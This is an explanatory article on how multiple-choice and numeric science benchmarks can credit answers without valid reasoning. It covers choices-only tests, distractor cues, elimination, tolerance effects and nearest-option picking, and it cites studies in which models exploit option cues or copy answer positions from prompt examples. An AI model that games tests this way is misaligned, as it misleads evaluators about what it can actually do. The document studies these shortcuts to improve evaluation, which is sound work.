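# Answer-format shortcuts in multiple-choice and numeric science benchmarks

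## What does a science benchmark check when it grades only a letter or a number?

A science benchmark is a fixed set of questions in subjects such as physics, chemistry and biology, each with an answer that its makers consider correct. Developers and outside evaluators give the questions to a language model (the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT) and publish the percentage of its answers that match the stored ones. Many of the best-known benchmarks grade only the letter of a multiple-choice option or a number, which a program accepts if it is close enough to the stored answer. The model usually writes out its working first, but the working does not affect the score.

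Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models, reproduces a typical item. Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the model has to say which energy difference would let an experimenter clearly distinguish the two levels. The question without its options is called the *stem*. The options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ eV. The *reference answer*, or key, is the option the benchmark treats as correct, here 10⁻⁴ eV, and the wrong options are *distractors*.

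A physicist would reach the answer using the energy–time uncertainty relation. A state with lifetime τ has an energy spread of roughly ħ/τ, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷ eV for the shorter-lived state, and 10⁻⁴ eV is the only option larger than that. Somebody who knows only that a wide gap is easier to see than a narrow one would pick the largest option and get the same mark. Vals AI's prompt does tell the model to reason step by step and finish with a fixed sentence naming its choice. A short text-matching rule, which Vals AI took from the original GPQA paper, then extracts the letter from that sentence.

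### Why answer-only grading spread

Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a quick and objective alternative to grading essays, and later warned that tests built on them reduce learning to finding shortcuts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* and find that multiple choice has the same appeal in AI, where grading it is fast, objective and easy to automate.

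Multiple-choice questions avoid a problem with grading free responses. Grading a free response means deciding whether it belongs to the set of correct answers. This is hard when the answer is a phrase or a sentence, because a correct answer can have too many paraphrases to list. A multiple-choice question shows the model one correct answer and several distractors, so the grader only has to compare the chosen letter with the correct one. But this changes the task, because the model no longer has to produce a correct answer, only to distinguish it from a few wrong ones.

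A numeric answer is almost as convenient to grade as a letter, and the question doesn't include any candidate answers. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) chose free numeric answers for *SciBench* partly to make guessing harder. They used only problems with a single number as the answer and converted each answer to a decimal, so √2/π became 0.450. A model's number rarely matches the reference to the last digit, so the grader needs a *relative tolerance*, the largest fractional difference from the reference that still counts as correct. SciBench allows 5%, so it accepts an answer x if |x − r|/|r| ≤ 0.05, where r is the reference number.

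In the same paper, Wang and colleagues used rubrics from course instructors to grade the models' solutions to a separate set of 103 university exam problems. This takes more work than the 5% check, which needs one line of code and always gives the same result for the same answer. Someone has to write a rubric for each exam and someone has to apply it to each solution, and two graders using the same rubric may disagree.

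### Six benchmarks and where models stand on them

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in 2020. It has about 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects, including the sciences, law, history and medicine. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Top scores are now close to the maximum. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), lists a score of 96% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on "GMMLU", apparently a multilingual version of the test.

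MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has 12,000 questions in 14 subject areas, according to the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, an evaluation company. Its makers raised the number of options from four to ten, which lowers the expected score from random guessing to 10%. Chandak and colleagues note that the makers used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to write the additional wrong options.

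GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is smaller and more specialised. Experts wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, aiming for problems that a web search would not solve. Evaluators mostly use the Diamond subset, which contains 198 questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that no more than one in three non-experts got right. Artificial Analysis quotes human scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. Those figures must be for GPQA as a whole, since the Diamond questions were selected partly because experts got them right.

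The leading models score near the maximum on GPQA Diamond. The tracker LLM Reference ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon first, with 96.4% in an October 2026 run by the research group Epoch AI. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 reports 96.0% for the same model. These scores are effectively tied, since one question is worth half a percentage point. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated.

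Developers' own GPQA figures seem fairly trustworthy. Epoch AI compared them with its own runs for models released between 2023 and 2025 and found close agreement in most cases. Scores for some Claude models depend on how evaluators handle questions that Anthropic's safety filters block. Evaluators usually let an older model answer them. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 scores 93.18% with this method and 55.56% if every refusal counts as a failure.

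SuperGPQA used language models to help extend the GPQA approach to 285 graduate disciplines and about 26,500 questions. Random guessing scores 10%.

SciBench, the numeric benchmark of the group, has 869 problems from ten college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. Many need calculus or differential equations. GPT-4 had the best score in the 2024 paper, 43.22%, when it wrote Python code to do its arithmetic. That score is out of date, since the paper tested models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

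Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a mixture of multiple-choice and short-answer items, all suited to automatic grading. The short-answer items require *answer matching*, in which the model answers without seeing options and a second model judges whether the answer agrees with the reference answer. Of the six tests, only this one leaves models much room to improve. In February 2026 the highest score in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) was 53.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools. By September OpenAI's table had Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% with tools, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%. Of the six tests, that table includes only GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

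### What a score is made of

The usual adjustment for guessing is *chance-corrected accuracy*. If a model answers a fraction p of the questions correctly and each question has k options, the corrected value is

(p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Random guessing then scores 0 and a perfect paper 1. A raw score of 50% becomes 33% with four options and 44% with ten.

The correction deals with blind guessing and nothing else. To see what it leaves out, it helps to say what the score is supposed to measure. A *valid derivation* is working whose steps are sound and which establishes the answer without help from the options or the reference answer. A *credited answer* is one that the grader marks correct, however the model reached it. Every credited answer comes either with a valid derivation or without one, so

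P(credited) = P(correct | valid) × P(valid) + P(correct | invalid) × P(invalid)

P(valid) is the share of questions on which the model's working is a valid derivation, and P(invalid) is 1 − P(valid). P(correct | valid) is the chance that an answer is marked correct when the working is valid, and P(correct | invalid) is the chance that it is marked correct when the working is not.

P(correct | valid) should be near 1 in either format. It is lower when the reference answer is wrong or when the model's last line does not match the pattern the grader looks for. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives no points unless the answer is written as the word "Answer" followed by a letter, so a model with bad formatting can score below random guessing.

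The formats differ mainly in P(correct | invalid), the probability that the final answer is correct when the derivation is invalid. For a blind guess, it is 1/4 with four options, 1/10 with ten, and close to zero for a free number. But a model whose derivation has failed rarely guesses blindly. It may have ruled out two of the options, or the wording of the options may reveal the right one. In the numeric format, its mistake may change the result by less than the tolerance. Each of these raises P(correct | invalid) above the blind-guess value, and the chance correction accounts for none of them.

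The chance correction is a special case of the identity. Suppose every valid derivation gets the mark and every invalid one ends in a random pick among k options. Then P(credited) = P(valid) + (1 − P(valid))/k, and solving for P(valid) gives the chance-corrected accuracy. This accuracy therefore equals the share of valid derivations only if a model without a valid derivation does no better than random guessing.

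If a model scores 96.4% on four-option questions, the share of answers it validly derived depends on P(correct | invalid), the probability that an answer is correct when its derivation is invalid. That share is 95.2% if the probability is 0.25, 92.8% if it is 0.5, and 82% if it is 0.8. In the last case, about 15% of the credited answers have no valid derivation, compared with about 1% in the first. The values 0.5 and 0.8 are arbitrary, but the score alone does not rule them out. Finding the actual share requires measuring P(correct | invalid) or reading the model's working.

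### One pendulum, four graders

A single problem shows how the factor changes. A pendulum 1.00 m long swings with an amplitude of 40 degrees, and g = 9.81 m/s². What is its period?

Most students know the formula T₀ = 2π√(L/g), which gives 2.01 s. It rests on an approximation that replaces the sine of the swing angle with the angle itself, in radians. For small swings the two are nearly equal. At 40 degrees the sine is about 8% smaller than the angle, so gravity pulls the bob back less strongly than the formula assumes and the real pendulum is slower. The correction is a series in the amplitude θ₀:

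T = T₀ (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …)

With θ₀ = 0.698 the bracket comes to 1.031 and the true period to 2.07 s. The familiar formula is 3.0% low.

Now let a model apply the small-angle formula, say nothing about the amplitude, and arrive at 2.01 s.

| Grader | What happens to 2.01 s | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice: 0.33, 1.03, 2.07 or 4.14 s | It is not on the list, and the nearest option is 2.07 s | Credited |
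| Number, 5% relative tolerance | It is 3.0% from the reference answer | Credited |
| Number, 1% relative tolerance | It is 3.0% from the reference answer | Not credited |
| Reader who checks whether the approximation applies | The formula does not hold to this precision at 40 degrees | Not credited |

All four rows show the same working. For this mistake, P(correct | invalid) is 1 under the first two graders and 0 under the other two.

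The multiple-choice result depends on the distractors. Two are half and twice the true period, and another, 0.33 s, comes from omitting the factor 2π. They catch a student who misremembers the formula, but not one who remembers it correctly and uses it where it doesn't apply. If the options had included 2.01 s, the same working would have earned no mark.

The 1% grader correctly rejects this answer, but only because the error is larger than 1%. At an amplitude of 20 degrees, the formula is only about 0.8% low, so a model that never considered the amplitude would pass. With a 5% tolerance, it would pass up to about 51 degrees. Only the reader rejects the answer for its actual fault, which is using the formula without checking that the amplitude is small enough. The reader could also give credit to a model that wrote 2.01 s and added that the true value is about 3% higher, which the 1% grader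 could not.

Answer-only grading loses information about wrong answers too. Wang and colleagues show GPT-4 attempting a problem on black-body radiation whose reference answer is 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶. In one attempt, the model wrote down the right formula but made an arithmetic error. In another, it had Python for the arithmetic but put one of the two wavelengths in the wrong place in the formula. Both attempts score zero, although a calculator would fix the first error and only a better grasp of the equation would fix the second.

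Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, tested automatic detectors that are meant to judge a model's reasoning. They replaced the final answer in models' written solutions with the correct one and left the reasoning unchanged. The swap substantially changed how well several detectors separated good solutions from bad ones. A grader that compares only final answers would mark every altered solution correct, even where the reasoning was flawed.

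## How can a model choose the right option without seeing the question?

The choices-only test removes the question from a multiple-choice item and asks a model to pick an answer from the options alone. The model's accuracy on this test is called the *choices-only baseline*. On the main science benchmarks, this baseline is higher than the score for blind guessing, so the options themselves must contain some information about which one is right.

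A chemistry question in MMLU-Pro asks for the total change in entropy when 14 g of nitrogen doubles its volume in an isothermal reversible expansion. The gas gains nR ln 2, about 2.88 J/K, and its surroundings lose the same amount because the process is reversible, so the total is zero. Nine of the ten options are numbers followed by "J/K". The tenth, which is correct, is "0" with no unit. Somebody who knows nothing about entropy could pick it because it looks different. Chandak and colleagues found that a classifier chose the correct option for this item without seeing the question.

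### Prompting a model and training a classifier

The simpler version of the test prompts an existing model with the options but not the stem. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open models (Llama 2, Falcon, Mixtral and Phi-2) this way on the benchmarks MMLU, ARC (grade-school science) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene). Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples, also without stems. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did better than always naming the most common correct letter would have. Llama 2 did best, with 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline.

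The models may have seen the test items in training. To check, the researchers restored the question and made the options useless by replacing all four with the right answer, leaving them blank, or deleting them. A model that had memorised the letter of the right answer could still give it. Accuracy rose above the baseline only once, and barely. This is good evidence that the models hadn't memorised the letters. But they could have remembered the wording of the right answers without the letters, in which case they would fail these prompts and still do well on the choices-only test.

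Models can also pick up the right option from solved examples in the prompt. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, made 1,000 four-option items out of random words, assigned the keys at random, and put five solved examples before each item. The items gave no basis for choosing an answer, yet some models scored above 95% and none averaged below 40%. The researchers had moved the right answer to different positions, each time matching the position in the examples to that in the test item, and the models picked up the pattern. OpenAI's GPT-OSS referred to the examples' answers in its written reasoning. Ordinary benchmarks don't match the positions this way, so the effect probably contributed little to the 2024 scores, but a prompt without examples is safer.

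In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, without giving them examples. They used 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All the models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning before answering significantly raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs, compared with 25 of 36 when the models could also read the question. It raised GPT-5 Mini's choices-only accuracy on MMLU from 42.6% to 49.2%. In a separate test, giving GPT-5 Mini more reasoning effort added only a little.

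In the other version of the test, the researcher removes the stems from part of a benchmark, trains a classifier to pick the key from the options, and scores it on items it hasn't seen. Training lets the classifier learn patterns peculiar to that benchmark, such as a tendency for the key to be the longest option, whereas a prompted model can use only the strategies it already has. The prompted score therefore reflects what a given model can do with the options without further training, while the classifier's score reflects how much information about the key the options contain.

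### What a small classifier scored

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, on a benchmark's training set if it had one. Otherwise they split the test set in half at random, trained the model on one half and tested it on the other.

| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Classifier without the stem | Chance-corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
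| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |

The raw scores make MMLU and MMLU-Pro look about equally exposed, but after the correction MMLU-Pro's score is nearly double that of MMLU.

These scores pool all subjects and don't separate out physics or chemistry. This matters because numeric options offer fewer verbal cues than options written as sentences.

Each score is a lower bound on how well any classifier could separate right options from wrong ones, because another classifier might find patterns that this one missed. For items with two options, the best possible accuracy is (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the distribution of option pairs in which the right answer comes first and the distribution in which it comes second. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.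 After correcting for chance, the best possible accuracy is d. The classifier scored 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, so d is at least about 0.66 for that test.

The same experiments show how loose the bound can be. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone without training, and 41% after training. DeBERTa, an older and smaller model, matched Qwen's result on MMLU but learned nothing from the ten-option benchmarks, although Qwen had learned from the same options. GPT-5 Mini scored 49.2% on a sample of MMLU, ten points above the trained classifier.

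GPQA is harder to assess because it is too small for this kind of experiment to work well. Splitting the Diamond subset in half leaves only 99 questions to train on and 99 to score, so even 33% accuracy would lie within two standard errors of blind guessing. Chandak and colleagues also note that GPQA's makers took explicit measures against choices-only shortcuts. SuperGPQA's 34% shouldn't stand in for a GPQA score, because language models helped to write SuperGPQA.

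### What makes the right option stand out

The bare "0" in the entropy item stands out by its format, but an option can also stand out by its content. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the stem, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

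A numeric option can also stand out by its size. In the GPQA item about two quantum states, three options lie between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁸ eV, while the correct answer, 10⁻⁴ eV, is four powers of ten from the nearest one. The item shows that a calculation question written by experts can contain such a cue, but one item is not evidence about GPQA as a whole.

Length and specificity can give away the correct option. The question writer has to make that option indisputably correct, which often takes extra detail, while the distractors have no such requirement. In an MMLU-Pro biology question about which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria, the correct option lists six structures and the other nine list three each.

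People often write distractors by changing one feature of the right answer at a time, which leaves another cue. Suppose the options are 2π√(L/g), π√(L/g), 2π√(g/L) and 2πL/g. Three of the four begin with 2π, three contain L/g rather than g/L, and three have a square root. Only 2π√(L/g) has all three features, so the writer probably made the others from it. The pendulum options discussed earlier have the same weakness, since all three distractors derive from 2.07 s. Guides for exam writers call this a convergence cue and warn against it.

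A model could pick the option least like the others or the one most like them, but it can't tell from the options alone which rule to use. A classifier can learn from the training items which rule works on a particular benchmark, while a prompted model has to guess and may guess badly. In the written reasoning that Balepur and colleagues analysed, reliance on shallow cues was associated with wrong answers on ARC, but with neither right nor wrong answers on MMLU.

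The 2024 study by Balepur and colleagues tested whether models compare the options or judge each one separately. It showed the options one at a time and asked whether each was correct. If a model accepted several options, its score was the chance of picking the right one at random from those it accepted. It scored 0.25 if it rejected every option and 0 if it accepted only wrong ones. On ARC and MMLU, models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so part of their success came from comparison. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with single options. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so models may be able to recognize a wrong option by its style without comparing it with the others. Seeing the long options together may also have confused those two models.

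### Distractors written by language models

MMLU-Pro has a similar mixture, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote its six extra distractors. A classifier that could recognise all six by their style would only have to choose among the other four options. The classifier scored 39% on MMLU, which has four options, so its 41% on MMLU-Pro is about what one would expect if it could do this. The experiment did not check whether it does, and the comparison is loose because the two benchmarks do not contain the same questions. Still, the comparison shows how extra distractors can fail to make guessing harder.

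A tool called YourBench used a language model to write the questions and options for a replica of MMLU, and Chandak and colleagues got 61% on it from the options alone. They also tested GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag filtered to remove many of the items that prompted models could answer without the context. The trained classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original, so the filtering evidently left many cues that a trained model could use.

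*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined the quality of the added distractors, using language models to check multiple-choice items against, among other things, a 19-rule guide for exam writers. The models flagged implausible distractors in 7% of MMLU items and 17% of MMLU-Pro items, and more than one correct option in 10% and 22% respectively. For example, one MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but one of the new distractors, "does not change", means the same thing.

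Implausible distractors are easy to rule out, which helps a model that hasn't derived the answer. If a distractor is also correct, a model can lose the mark even when its derivation is sound. Ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, and an unknown part of that drop comes from questions with two right answers.

### Working out the missing question

A model can also succeed from the choices alone by inferring what the question is about, without relying on a cue of this kind. Given the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might choose the soda can because it is the only one to do with drinks. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling, and choose the can because it is the one that people recycle. The second route requires knowledge of the subject and gives the right answer for the right reason. Balepur and colleagues use this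 example to argue that choices-only accuracy is a poor measure of how flawed a benchmark is.

In 2024, Balepur and colleagues used one prompt to ask models for the question that would best explain the options, and a second to ask them to answer that question. Models did about as well this way as when they were shown only the options and asked to choose. Balepur and colleagues then read the questions Llama 2 had invented for ARC, in the 43 cases where the model had picked the correct option and one of the options answered the invented question. In 42% of these cases, the invented question meant the same as the real one.

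Newer models seem to be better at choosing the right option without seeing the question. For the 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues took 180 examples of models' reasoning on ARC when shown only the options, half from correct answers and half from wrong ones, and sorted them by strategy. They did the same for MMLU. Besides using shallow cues, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out options that were false as statements, noted what several options had in common, and guessed the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one for 83% of correct answers on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% of wrong answers.

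Written reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, so the researchers tested it. They altered 42 ARC items, for instance by duplicating the right option or replacing it with "banana", and in every case the models either mentioned the change or switched to another answer. GPT-5 could also predict a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. The researchers still treat the reasoning as soft evidence, which seems right. The match between the question a model inferred and the real one is the strongest evidence, because anyone can check it without relying on the model's account of its reasoning.

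The BenchMarker audit applied this idea to whole benchmarks. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the options for up to 1,000 items per benchmark. They chose an answer by majority vote and also guessed the question. BenchMarker flagged an item as having a shortcut if the answer was correct but the guessed question did not match the real one.

- On MMLU the models solved 49% of items without the stem, and the tool flagged 9%.
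- On SuperGPQA they solved 27%, and the tool flagged 10%.

About four-fifths of the successes on MMLU came with a recovered question, as did a little under two-thirds of those on SuperGPQA. The tool's judge was fairly lenient, because it also accepted a guessed question if knowing its answer would probably be enough to answer the real one. On a sample with human labels, GPT-5 agreed with the human 82% of the time about whether an item had a shortcut.

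Even the small flagged shares may overstate the effect of cues, because they include lucky guesses. On MMLU, the models solved about 40% of items with a matching question. Blind guessing on the other 60% would get another 15% of the whole set right, or somewhat less with a majority vote, but the tool flagged only 9%. On SuperGPQA, guessing could account for up to 8 of the 10 points. The audit's results on AQuA, a set of five-option algebra problems, are consistent with this explanation. The models solved 22% of its items from the options, close to the 20% expected from guessing, and the tool flagged 20%. AQuA is probably a better guide to calculation questions in physics than MMLU as a whole, and its results suggest that prompted models gain little from a list of numbers alone. This does not hold for every set, since the models solved 38% of a set of SAT mathematics problems. Both sets have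 fewer than 130 items.

A model may also reconstruct a question from its options because it saw the item in training, which would look the same as inferring it. BenchMarker found 45% of the sampled MMLU items online but only 6% of the SuperGPQA items, and the models recovered the question more often on MMLU. None of the guessed questions in the 2025 study matched the original word for word, which is evidence against simple recall but doesn't rule out a vaguer memory of the item.

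The audit seems to conflict with the classifier experiment, which found a lot of exploitable information in SuperGPQA, but the difference in method may explain this. On SuperGPQA, a trained four-billion-parameter classifier scored 34%, while three of the strongest models of 2025 scored 27% with a prompt. On MMLU, the classifier scored 39% and the prompted models scored 49%. These results would make sense if guessing from MMLU's options mostly takes knowledge, which the large models have, and SuperGPQA's options contain patterns that a model finds only by training on other SuperGPQA items. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the classifier's score overstates what a model would gain from SuperGPQA's options in an ordinary evaluation, unless its developer had trained it on similar items.

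### Do models use these cues when they can read the question?

In a real evaluation the model sees the question stem, so it doesn't need to guess the question and may have no reason to exploit the options, even if it could. This is the main objection to reading choices-only scores as a measure of inflated results. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tested this objection with a *contrast set*.

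A contrast set consists of pairs of questions with the same options but different answers. For example, both questions in a pair might offer "the sun" and "the rain", with "the sun" correct for one and "the rain" for the other. A model that uses only the options will choose the same one both times and get exactly one question right, so cues in the options can't raise its accuracy above 50%.

Balepur and Rudinger built their pairs from 7,611 existing questions in six datasets. They linked two questions whenever the right answer to each was nearly the same as a distractor in the other, then used the two right answers as the options for both. This gave a contrast set of 820 questions. Twelve models from 2023 and 2024, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and Yi, answered the original questions and the contrast set with the question text visible. Models that owed their high rank to cues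 should have dropped in the ranking on the contrast set, but none fell far. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two rankings was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Of the 66 pairs of models, only about four changed order with five examples and about three with ten.

Balepur and Rudinger conclude that the models did not earn their ranks by exploiting the options. That conclusion is sound for those models and questions, but a ranking can stay the same even if every model uses cues. A model that has valid derivations for a share v of the questions, and a chance c of picking the key on the rest, scores v + (1 − v)c, by the identity given earlier. If c is below 1 and the same for all models, the score rises with v, so the models finish in the same order whether c is 0.25 or 0.45. The scores do change, from 55% to 67% for a model with v = 0.4.

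The result is also limited evidence about graduate science, because the six datasets cover commonsense and elementary science, where a model can often answer without a cue. A cue becomes useful when a derivation fails, which happens more often on hard physics problems. The contrast set also has only two options per question, so it doesn't show how a model would choose among ten.

The 2025 study also tested models on harder questions, from SuperGPQA. When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered without reasoning first, they did not score much better with the question stem than without it. Balepur and colleagues think this suggests that the models' ordinary scores may have come partly from the options. When the models reasoned before answering, they scored clearly better with the stem.

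In the BenchMarker audit, Balepur and colleagues gave ten models the full items and compared their accuracy on flagged and unflagged ones. The models did better on flagged items in SuperGPQA (53% against 47%) but slightly worse on those in MMLU (76% against 80%). Removing the flagged items from all 12 benchmarks in the audit left the ranking of the ten models unchanged, but this again tests only rankings. The accuracy gap on SuperGPQA is consistent with cue use, although the flagged items might also just be easier. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a contrast set built from graduate science problems, scored by accuracy as well as rank, with separate results for the problems a model cannot solve without the options.

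## What do the options give a model that can also read the question?

A model given both the question and the options can check each option against the physics or chemistry, which helps even when it can't derive the answer.

### Four ways to use a list of answers

The cheapest checks use units and limiting cases. Suppose two masses, m₁ and a lighter m₂, hang from a string over a frictionless, massless pulley, and the question asks for their acceleration. The options are:

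- g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂)
- g(m₁ + m₂)/(m₁ − m₂)
- g m₁/(m₁ + m₂)
- g(m₁ − m₂)

The last option has the units of a force, so it can't be an acceleration. Equal masses would balance, so their acceleration should be zero, but the second option becomes infinite and the third gives g/2. The solver can therefore pick the first option without writing an equation of motion.

A model can rule out numeric options that have an impossible sign or size. A chemistry question might ask for the pH of hydrochloric acid at 10⁻⁸ mol/L and offer 8.00, 6.98, 5.00 and 2.00. The textbook shortcut of taking the negative logarithm of the concentration gives 8.00, but that is wrong because adding acid can't make water alkaline. The acid supplies 10⁻⁸ mol/L of hydrogen ions and the water at most 10⁻⁷, so the pH can't be below about 6.96, which rules out 5.00 and 2.00. The model can therefore choose 6.98 without solving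 the quadratic equation that a derivation would need.

Other questions are easier to check than to solve, so the model can substitute each option into the question's conditions. The peak of the black-body spectrum, plotted by wavelength, lies at the positive x that satisfies x = 5(1 − e⁻ˣ), where x is the photon energy divided by kT. Without options, a model would normally find x numerically. Given the options 1.59, 2.82, 3.92 and 4.97, it can substitute each into the right-hand side. Only 4.97 gives the same value to two decimal places, while 3.92, for example, gives 4.90.

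A solver can also calculate a value that isn't listed and take the nearest option. A sample item in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) asks for the kinetic energy of an electron moving at half the speed of light, and offers 1.37, 2.05, 3.21 and 0.93 × 10⁻¹⁴ J. The worked solution uses the relativistic formula to get the correct value, 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁴ J, which isn't listed, and picks 1.37 as the closest. Taking the nearest option can also lead from a faulty calculation to the right answer, as with the pendulum earlier. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports models doing this on atmospheric science problems. But a solver that used the Newtonian formula for the electron would get 1.02 × 10⁻¹⁴ J, choose 0.93 and lose the mark.

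If a model's computed value is far from every option, the mismatch reveals an error and the model can try again. Suppose a question asks for the pressure of 2.0 mol of ideal gas in 10 L at 27 °C, with options of 1.2, 2.5, 4.9 and 9.8 atm. A model that doesn't convert the temperature to kelvin gets 0.44 atm, which isn't close to any option, so it checks its work and gets 4.9 atm. Without options, its final answer would probably have been 0.44 atm. The second calculation is sound, but the model did it only because its first result wasn't on the list. A question writer could prevent this by including 0.44 atm as a distractor.

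Models still eliminate options when they can read the question. Balepur and colleagues read models' reasoning on complete ARC and MMLU items and found many of the strategies the models had used without the stem, including elimination. The models usually used shallow shortcuts as a sanity check after solving the problem. On a question about a turtle's speed, for example, a model remarked that some of the options were too fast.

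### Why the chance correction misses elimination

The chance correction accounts only for blind guessing. Suppose a model derives the answer to 60% of four-option questions. On the other 40%, it rules out two distractors and guesses between the remaining two options, getting half of them right. Its score is 80%, which corrects to (0.80 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 73%. The correction removes about 7 of the 20 points that the model gained by elimination and guessing.

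Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measure this kind of gain by giving a model the same questions with and without options. If A_MC is its multiple-choice accuracy and A_FT its accuracy in free text, then

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k

E is the amount by which the model's multiple-choice score exceeds what it would score if it guessed blindly on the questions it can't solve. In the example, it would have scored 70% that way, so E is 0.10. The chance-corrected score is too high by E × k/(k − 1), which is 13 points here.

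The rows below repeat the same calculation with more options. In each row, the model derives 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from the options it can't rule out.

| Options | Left after elimination | Raw score | Chance-corrected | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 70% | 60% | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 80% | 73% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 10 | 64% | 60% | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 68% | 64% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 2 | 80% | 78% | 0.16 |

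Going from four options to ten helps only if the model can't eliminate the added distractors. If it can still narrow the list to two, its raw score stays at 80% and the corrected score overstates what the model knows by more than before, because the correction for ten options subtracts less.

E cannot exceed (1 − A_FT)(k − 1)/k, so a model that scores 95% in free text on four-option questions has an E of at most about 0.04, even if it finds the right option every time its derivation fails. A small E on a nearly saturated benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how the model handles questions it can't solve. E also combines the effects of everything that makes multiple choice easier than free text, including wording cues and correct free-text answers that the grader rejects.

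### Reasoning before or after the options appear

Raman and colleagues tested 27 open models of up to about 72 billion parameters on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, the mathematics sets GSM8K, MATH and AIME 2025, and a test of economic reasoning. To make the formats comparable, they dropped questions whose wording depends on the options, such as those containing "which of the following". This cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130.

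Each model answered in several formats:

- It saw the options from the start and reasoned before choosing.
- It saw no options, reasoned and gave a free answer.
- It reasoned and gave a free answer, then saw the options and chose one.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 percentage points higher when they saw the options from the start than when they answered in free text. Blind guessing accounts for part of this gain, about 10 points for a model that gets 60% right in free text. After the researchers allowed for guessing, most of the strongest reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, still gained more from the options than any non-reasoning model did. Small models often did worse with options than without, because the wrong options misled them.

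Some of the gap probably comes from strict grading of the free-text answers. A program compared each answer with the reference and rejected a number with more digits than the reference unless the extra digits were right. If the reference was 2.01, a model that answered 2.013 was marked wrong in free text but could still pick 2.01 from a list. This would raise E even if the model did not exploit the options.

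The researchers also checked how much of the gap came from choosing the nearest option. When a reasoning model got a question right with options but wrong without them, it chose the option nearest to the answer it gave without them about 23% of the time. The share was 21% for the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, similar for the large non-reasoning models Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B, and 86% for Gemma 3 12B. For the larger models, most of the gain must therefore come from something else, such as elimination, back-substitution or a second attempt.

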